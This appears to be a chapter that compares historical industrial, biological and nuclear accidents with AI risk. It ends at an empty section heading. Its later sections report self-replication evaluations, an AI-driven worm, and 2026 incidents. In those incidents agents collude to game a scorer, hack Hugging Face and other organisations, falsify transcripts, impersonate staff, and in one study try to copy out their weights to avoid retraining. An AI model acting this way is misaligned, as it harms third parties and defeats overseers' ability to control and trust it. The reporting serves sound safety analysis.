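During the preparations the reactor's power fell almost to zero. The operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it again, then went ahead with the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 or more. They had also switched off several safety systems. When the test began at 1:23 a.m., the pumps slowed and more of the water turned to steam. After 36 seconds someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods went in together, their graphite drove the power up, and the reactor blew apart within seconds.

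The operators at Chernobyl broke rules, but they did not know that the shutdown button could set off a power surge. Engineers had noticed the effect in 1983 at a similar reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, but nobody had explained its importance to the Chernobyl operators. Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1986 that the operators were mainly to blame. The agency's safety advisers accepted this at first, but in 1992, with better information, they attributed the accident much more to the reactor's design.

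*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the American security think tank CNAS, says that the Soviet authorities made the Chernobyl disaster worse by handling the crisis badly. They began to evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat only about 36 hours after the explosion. CNAS also points out that few people early in the Cold War, when attention was on the arms race, would have expected the period's worst nuclear catastrophe to come from an obscure power station.

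The Chernobyl accident killed about 30 people within a few months, two of them on the night of the explosion and 28 from radiation sickness. Estimates of the later deaths differ widely, because nobody can tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. The TORCH report, which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned, put the worldwide total at 30,000 to 60,000.

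Most of the difference comes from how many lightly exposed people each group included. If a tiny dose carries a tiny risk, hundreds of millions of tiny doses would add up to thousands of deaths. Nobody can check this by observation, so the UN's scientific committee on radiation declined to publish a projection. Even 60,000 deaths would be far fewer than a million.

Chernobyl happened without commercial competition. The Soviet state owned the reactor, the grid and the factories that used the electricity, yet pressure to keep producing delayed the test until night. Removing competition between AI companies would not necessarily remove the pressure to cut corners.

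### Escapes from laboratories

In April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later defected, a worker had removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but the supervisor didn't copy it into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

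At least 66 people died in the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat for more than a decade. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a laboratory on the same day. It estimated that the spores that escaped from the laboratory weighed between a few milligrams and about a gram. The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person.

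SARS, which spreads between people, killed 774 in the epidemic of 2002–03. Within a year of the epidemic's end, the virus had infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The worker in Singapore was a student studying West Nile virus who did not know that SARS had contaminated the samples. In Beijing, two researchers caught the disease separately. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed it on to others. The Beijing outbreak reached nine cases before health officials stopped it by tracing contacts and quarantining hundreds of people.

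The 1977 influenza is the only candidate for a worldwide epidemic caused by research. A strain of H1N1 appeared in China and the Soviet Union that year and then spread globally. It mostly affected people under about 26, because older people were immune from exposure to almost identical strains that had circulated around 1950. A virus that spreads naturally for 27 years should have mutated much more, so this one had probably been in a freezer for that time. An often-repeated estimate is 700,000 deaths, but the evidence for it is weak.

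Researchers disagree about how the virus left the freezer. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall found an ordinary laboratory leak less likely than a vaccine trial that went wrong, perhaps because researchers gave people a live virus that they had not weakened enough. Such a trial would still be an accident if nobody intended the epidemic, but better laboratory seals would not have prevented it.

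Laboratories are one of the few places where anyone has published an accident rate that bears on a global catastrophe. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), who wanted a moratorium on experiments that make influenza more transmissible, started from American records of high-containment laboratories. Workers there had caught four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby then took a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible influenza would start a wide outbreak:

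chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = 0.002 × 0.05 to 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.01% to 0.1%

Ron Fouchier, who did experiments of this kind in Rotterdam, replied in 2015 that his laboratory had many extra precautions. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond a worker there less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe the best one. But he got his estimate by multiplying together the assumed success rates of his precautions. An estimate that small has the problem Ord and colleagues described for colliders, which is that the argument behind it may be wrong. It could be wrong, for example, if someone removed a filter, as happened at Sverdlovsk.

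There is no similar rate for AI. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have kept since 2018, received a record 253 reports in 2024 (Cuthbertson, *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety to be taken seriously*). But nobody knows how much AI use those reports came from, and Mario Herger, a technology researcher whom Cuthbertson interviewed, thinks the number is rising simply because more people use AI.

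### False alarms of nuclear attack

A nuclear war started by mistake would be a global catastrophe, and warning systems have falsely reported an attack several times. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar stations and checked the satellite data directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

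NORAD then moved its testing to a separate facility, which dealt with the cause of the first false alarm. Seven months later a faulty computer chip caused two more, which the move could not have prevented.

The best-known case happened on 26 September 1983 at a Soviet warning centre outside Moscow. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, saw five American missiles on his screen. Procedure required him to report an attack to his superiors, but Cuthbertson recounts that he refused because he did not trust the computer. The recently installed system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles. Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed them.

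Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can establish Cuthbertson's claim that this was the closest the world has ever come to armageddon. In both cases, somebody could compare the alarm with another source of information and had a few minutes to do it. Cuthbertson suggests that an AI in Petrov's place might have caused a disaster. That would depend on its instructions, but a system built only to apply the procedure would have passed the warning on.

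### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper for the Kemeny commission, thought that looking for the guilty operator or the bad valve missed the point. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. He identified two properties that make a system dangerous in this way:

- **Interactive complexity** means that parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.
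- **Tight coupling** means that one event follows another so quickly and so rigidly that people have no time or slack to interrupt the sequence.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually fix a problem before it does much harm. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Perrow's theory implies that any system with both properties "will inevitably experience a system accident". Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

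Three Mile Island fits this description. The stuck relief valve, the misleading light, the closed backup valves and the paper tag were all minor faults, and no engineer had considered them in combination. Perrow also warned that safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added late as a safety measure came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

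Perrow also saw a contradiction in managing such plants. They need central control and strict drill, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but they also need the people closest to a problem to use their own judgement, because complexity produces problems that nobody at the centre can foresee. He did not believe that an organisation could do both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and strictly limit recombinant DNA research.

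### The reply from high-reliability researchers

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. The researchers spent time with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear power plant and on US Navy aircraft carriers.

They found an answer to Perrow's contradiction on the carriers. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. The crews also trained constantly, checked each other's work, and rewarded people who admitted errors. In one much-repeated story, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, which could have wrecked an engine. The officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched,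 and they commended him the next day.

This is good evidence that organisation makes a large difference. It is less clear that other industries can copy the method, because carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, and the Navy does not have to earn a profit.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that seemed to favour the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accidental war, and no such war had occurred. If that school was right, the archives should record few close calls and show that commanders had learned from them.

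Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, on the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off instead. The pilots were already on their way when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

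In another case, a safety measure created the danger. The air force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over Thule in Greenland so that its crew could tell commanders whether an attack had destroyed the warning radar there. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, without a nuclear explosion. If it had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this.

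Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better than La Porte's. He also found that organisations learned less than they claimed to, because officers had reasons to hide mistakes or blame them on individuals. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could eliminate accidents. Perrow's theory also has to explain why there has been no accidental nuclear war. The close calls Sagan described can be read as failures of the safety system or as proof that one of its layers always held. But on several occasions the last layer was one person acting quickly, and it would be rash to rely on that for centuries.

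### How well the theory fits AI

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his reasons for thinking that AI systems are prone to normal accidents: the systems are complex and opaque, they interact very fast, their designers have aims besides safety, and developers are racing each other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* adds that as AI components take over more of a larger system, its operators understand it less well.

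*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the related field of systems safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and rules. Engineers can verify that every component meets its specification and still not know how the components will behave together in use. An AI model's high test score is therefore weak evidence that a hospital or power grid relying on the model is safe.

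A small accident at OpenAI shows the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a model to write cheerful text by rewarding outputs that people rated highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people liked least. This alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a second term, and that kept the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so that is what the model learned to write. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

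In this case, hidden interactions led a rule meant to prevent offensive text to produce it. The failure caused no harm because the model was not connected to anything important. How tightly an AI system is coupled to the world depends on what people allow it to do. A person who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it has time to catch a mistake, but there is much less time when an AI agent can run commands on thousands of computers. Perrow's theory therefore gives developers a practical reason to keep delays, human approvals and separate networks, even though these slow systems down.

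In other respects, the theory fits AI less well. Perrow was explaining how reliable parts can fail together, but today's AI models often make mistakes on their own. His theory also gives no accident rates, so nobody can use it to predict whether a serious AI accident will happen next year or in fifty years.

Perrow himself did not think the most famous disasters were normal accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that his 1999 edition attributed Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, to serious management failures and did not regard them as inevitable. Writers who cite Chernobyl to show that AI accidents are bound to happen therefore disagree with Perrow, whose theory it is. If a future AI disaster resembles Chernobyl, better management could have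 prevented it.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation. This standard is hard to meet because AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas an aircraft carrier crew becomes reliable through years of practice with familiar equipment.

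Neither theory deals much with an AI agent that looks for a way around its containment and may understand the system's interactions better than its operators do. Safety layers work best when they fail independently, but such an agent could find the gap in each one.

### What people repaired afterwards

After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, so one company's accident had damaged all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees popularized the description of plant owners as "hostages of each other". In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies extreme events at the University of Bath, recommends INPO as a model for AI companies.

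INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site. It grades the plants, shares the grades with chief executives across the industry, and circulates reports of faults so that every plant learns about near misses like the one at Davis-Besse. Insurers consider the grades when setting premiums.

Self-regulation had limits even here. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not change. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed for new management and got it. Bhardwaj accepts that private coordination works only when backed by public authority, and that companies could use talk of safety to hold back rivals.

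After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers redesigned the control rods in the remaining reactors of the same type, made the rods drop faster, required operators to keep more of them in the core, and altered the fuel so that losing water raised the power less sharply. In 1989, reactor operators around the world founded an association to inspect one another's plants. Chernobyl's other reactors went back into service, and the last of them ran until 2000.

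Engineers could make these repairs because each accident damaged only one reactor and left the others accessible. But incidents at Davis-Besse and Ignalina had already revealed the decisive fault in each design without hurting anyone, and the industry made its big changes only after the meltdown at Three Mile Island and the explosion at Chernobyl. Soviet officials also had seven years between those two accidents to learn from the first.

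### Talk of an AI "Chernobyl moment"

Many people now expect AI to have its own Chernobyl, but they mean different things by it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned of a "Chernobyl for AI" in 2023. Interesting Engineering's *Rise of AI* reports that even he found it hard to predict what such an event would look like.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, is mainly concerned that people will lose confidence in AI. He compares the risk to the *Hindenburg*, the German airship whose fire killed 36 people in 1937. Futurism quotes him as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. Such an event could have this effect even if the harm was quite small, as long as it was spectacular.

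AI probably would not disappear as airships did. Airlines could replace airships with aeroplanes, which were already faster. Nuclear power was harder to replace. Public support for it fell sharply, but the number of American reactors kept rising for another decade as companies finished the ones they had started. Many businesses already use AI, so its future after a disaster would probably look more like nuclear power's.

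Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Wired* in 2026 that almost everyone in the field agrees AI must not have a Chernobyl moment. Spider's Web's *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026) points out that he did not specify what would count as one. People who agree with him may therefore be picturing anything from a scandal to mass deaths.

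Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made a more definite prediction. In an interview that *The Guardian* published on 3 November 2026, he said he expected an AI Chernobyl "either later this year or next year". Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports that he had in mind a cyberattack on the power supply, or an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. According to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*, he said "We could recover from it" and that it would make world leaders take notice. Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде* reports that in a later television interview he compared the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face to Three Mile Island.

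*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack. Many insiders expected one within six to twelve months. OpenAI told Curi that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of a swarm of agents causing "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* reported that Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called this "far-fetched". None of these forecasts comes with a method that an outsider could check.

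A cyberattack by criminals using AI would be misuse, not an accident, and people would learn different lessons from it. Governments might respond by restricting who can use powerful models, without addressing the problem of agents that exceed their instructions. Curi expects a fight over blame after either kind of event.

### Whether a survivable disaster would help

Hinton hopes that a disaster people can recover from will persuade governments to act. The nuclear record gives some support to this hope, since the Three Mile Island accident killed nobody and still led the nuclear industry to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The record of accidents also suggests that an accident has to be public and expensive to have this effect. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak killed at least 66 people but changed little at the time, because the Soviet government concealed the cause.

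In 2021 Herger wrote of an "AI Pearl Harbour", and thought that AI safety would get priority only after an attack in which AI killed thousands of people or stole hundreds of billions of euros from a government. Cuthbertson worries that it may be too late by then.

AI systems could also be harder to fix after an accident than reactors were. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to have the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down while engineers made changes. Curi notes that anyone can already download many AI models, that much of the world economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and that experts doubt whether a legally required "kill switch" could turn off every system. A government could still stop a company from training its next model, but that is closer to refusing a licence for a new reactor than to shutting down existing ones.

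All the lessons in this record come from accidents that left investigators alive, institutions working and most of the world undamaged, so they cannot show how people would cope with an accident that took away their ability to respond. The fact that every false alarm ended harmlessly is also weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the Earth's survival was weak evidence in the collider debate. The close calls Sagan documented are better evidence because they show how the system failed even though the worst outcome did not happen. The equivalent for AI would be investigating small failures as thoroughly as Kemeny's commission investigated a meltdown.

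## Tests of AI systems and incidents in the real world

Nobody has built grey goo, but people have written self-copying programs for decades. One of the first to spread across the internet got out of its author's control in a single night.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network. He wanted to show how poor network security was. The worm deleted no files, and Morris had tried to keep it from slowing the machines it reached.

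Before installing itself, the worm checked whether a computer was already running a copy. Morris expected administrators to protect their machines by making them falsely report that they were, so he had the worm install another copy anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine, and computers ended up running so many copies that they could do almost nothing else.

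The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though both numbers were guesses. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and produced the first fixes within about a day. Most sites recovered within several days.

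Morris meant to enter the computers but not to disable them, so the incident was both misuse and an accident. A jury convicted him under a federal computer crime law. In 1991 an appeals court ruled that the government did not have to prove he had intended the damage.

The Morris worm could do everything a runaway replicator has to do, but only on two types of machine running one family of operating system. It had a few fixed ways of getting in, which people then closed.

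Later worms had the same weakness but did far more harm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Bill Joy had assumed in 2000 that self-copying programs could at worst disable a machine or a network. WannaCry did little more than that, but by 2017 hospitals depended on their computers, so disabling them disrupted health care.

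### What a self-copying AI system would need

A runaway nanomachine would need a description of itself, raw material, energy and a way to move. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines AI self-replication in similar terms. An agent has to put a complete, working copy of its model weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. The requirements correspond roughly like this:

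| Runaway nanomachine | Self-copying AI agent |
|---|---|
| A description of itself | Its model weights, plus the software that runs the model and lets it act |
| Raw material it can digest | Computing power, usually a server with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models |
| A way to extract material and energy | Money and accounts to rent servers, or the skill to break into them |
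| Movement | A network connection that can carry the weights |
| Survival against defenders | The ability to keep running when people try to shut it down |

One important difference is that an AI agent cannot make more GPUs, whereas a free-ranging nanomachine would turn leaves and wood into more machines. The agent can only occupy servers that people have built and keep supplying with electricity. The number of suitable servers therefore limits the number of copies, as carbon did in Freitas's calculation, and the servers' owners can switch them off.

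### Tests of the separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. The tests check whether an AI system can obtain model weights and computing power, copy a model onto that computing power, and keep the copy running there. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass a financial service's identity checks.

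*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Allowing ten attempts overstates how well a model would do in the real world, where a failed attempt at fraud or burglary may alert somebody.

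In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

The institute still thought that AI models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

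In the summer of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy a model onto a new machine and keep access to it.

### Copying from one machine to the next

Less than a year later, Air and colleagues tested the whole process in one run. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

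The researchers tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose weights stay on company servers. The Anthropic and OpenAI models could not copy themselves, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, to copy. Many runs ended early because the model refused to attack the server.

| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
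|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

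The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came almost entirely from the copying stage. All three Claude models gained full control of the server in nearly every run they did not refuse, but Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copy working. So models improved very quickly at a stage where the UK AI Security Institute had found them weak in 2025.

However, only the Qwen figures describe a system reproducing itself. The 81% is for Opus 4.6 making copies of a different model, and those copies would have had to carry on without Opus 4.6.

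The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each server had a different security weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

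That is a little under an hour per generation. If every copy made one more each hour, a single agent would become about a million in 20 hours. Freitas's nanomachines would reach a million in just over half an hour, but 20 hours is still far less time than organisations take to respond. In 2024 the security company Mandiant put the median time companies take to detect an intrusion at 10 days.

Growth like this also requires each copy to produce, on average, at least one more working copy before someone stops it. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, second-generation agents succeeded in 10 of 114 runs, so each would need about 11 attempts to replace itself. Third-generation agents succeeded in only 6 of 421 runs, mainly because the model refused in 327. A copy that keeps trying for days might manage that many attempts, but only if it can find enough servers to attack.

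Finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the test. The researchers told the agent which server to attack, and each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences. Each also had GPUs with enough memory for the model, which few servers on the public internet have. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so a defender could notice it being copied, although companies that work with AI move files of that size all the time.

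### A worm that runs on a language model

Guan and colleagues built a worm that can spread to many machines even if only a few have powerful GPUs. It uses an open-weight language model to plan a separate attack on each machine it finds. When it takes over a computer with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. When it takes over a weaker device, such as an internet-connected appliance, the worm's copy on that device sends its queries to the model on a captured GPU.

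Researchers planted common security weaknesses in an isolated network of 33 machines. They released the worm there 15 times and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained a high level of access to about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public after the model finished training, using published warnings about them. Patches stopped the older worms, and WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. A worm that can act on a new warning within days, and try another method when one fails, would be much harder to stop with patches.

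The experiment doesn't show how the worm would do against a well-defended network, because every machine had a known way in and the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. They also designed it to spread, so releasing it to do harm would be misuse rather than an accident. But the same design could cause an accident if someone released a worm as an experiment and misjudged how fast it would spread, as Morris did.

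### Whether a model would try without instructions

In both of these experiments, people set the system up to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether an AI system would try to copy itself without being instructed to.

As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of AI models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves. Other researchers have induced such attempts under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and came under operational pressure. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

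These results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. An agent might also copy itself without any wish to survive, for example to finish a task that is too large for one machine.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it from its list of tracked dangerous capabilities to a research category that does not hold up a release.

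### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began on 8 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an AI system can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

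Some of the tasks were impossible because no attack could exploit the flaw, which the people who wrote the tasks had not realised. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

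The agents shared the aim of tricking the automated scorer into passing them, and they divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of theirs on to more agents. Some collected information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

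The attack seems to have been pointless even for cheating. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check this.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its findings on the same day as METR. OpenAI said the damage outside the test was limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They exposed some private data and credentials, but OpenAI said they did not affect customer data or interrupt the service. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not detect unusual activity on its own side until 19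 July.

That delay is a problem for anyone who relies on early detection, as Freitas did for nanomachines. OpenAI had not noticed the attack by its own agents when the victim announced it. The investigators also found the agents' records partly unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They did not examine a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Stuart Russell's statement that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI" goes beyond what the METR investigators set out to check.

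In Perrow's terms this looks like a normal accident, because impossible tasks, imperfect isolation and a very persistent model combined in a way nobody had planned. The comparison is limited, though, because Perrow was writing about parts such as pumps and valves, which do not recruit each other.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, reported the next day. By September it had disclosed four incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. In each case, somebody had mistakenly left a security test connected to the internet:

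- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

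These incidents resemble the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, when data from an exercise entered the live warning system. At Anthropic, the exercises instead affected the real world. The models did roughly what the tests required, but to the wrong targets, so much of the fault lay in how people had set up the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own study. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Hindustan Times, apparently describing the same study, reports 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

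In another case, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private records, and some posed as Epoch staff. In three hours, Epoch logged 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared for the agents. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Trajectory Labs had not told the agents to break in. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

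Both this episode and the July attack started with an impossible task. Developers can try to remove such tasks from their tests, but users will sometimes ask for impossible things without knowing it.

The incidents reported in November were smaller. OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's agent Muse read an employee's private Signal messages, and that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open apps on employees' accounts at a security company. None of those attempts reached the company's data. Meta called the Muse cases isolated. California sued OpenAI that month, citing the attack on Hugging Face.

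Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. In September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Comparing these totals would require knowing what each source counted as an incident. People have also started to suspect AI when ordinary systems fail. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

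### Which parts of the runaway scenario have happened

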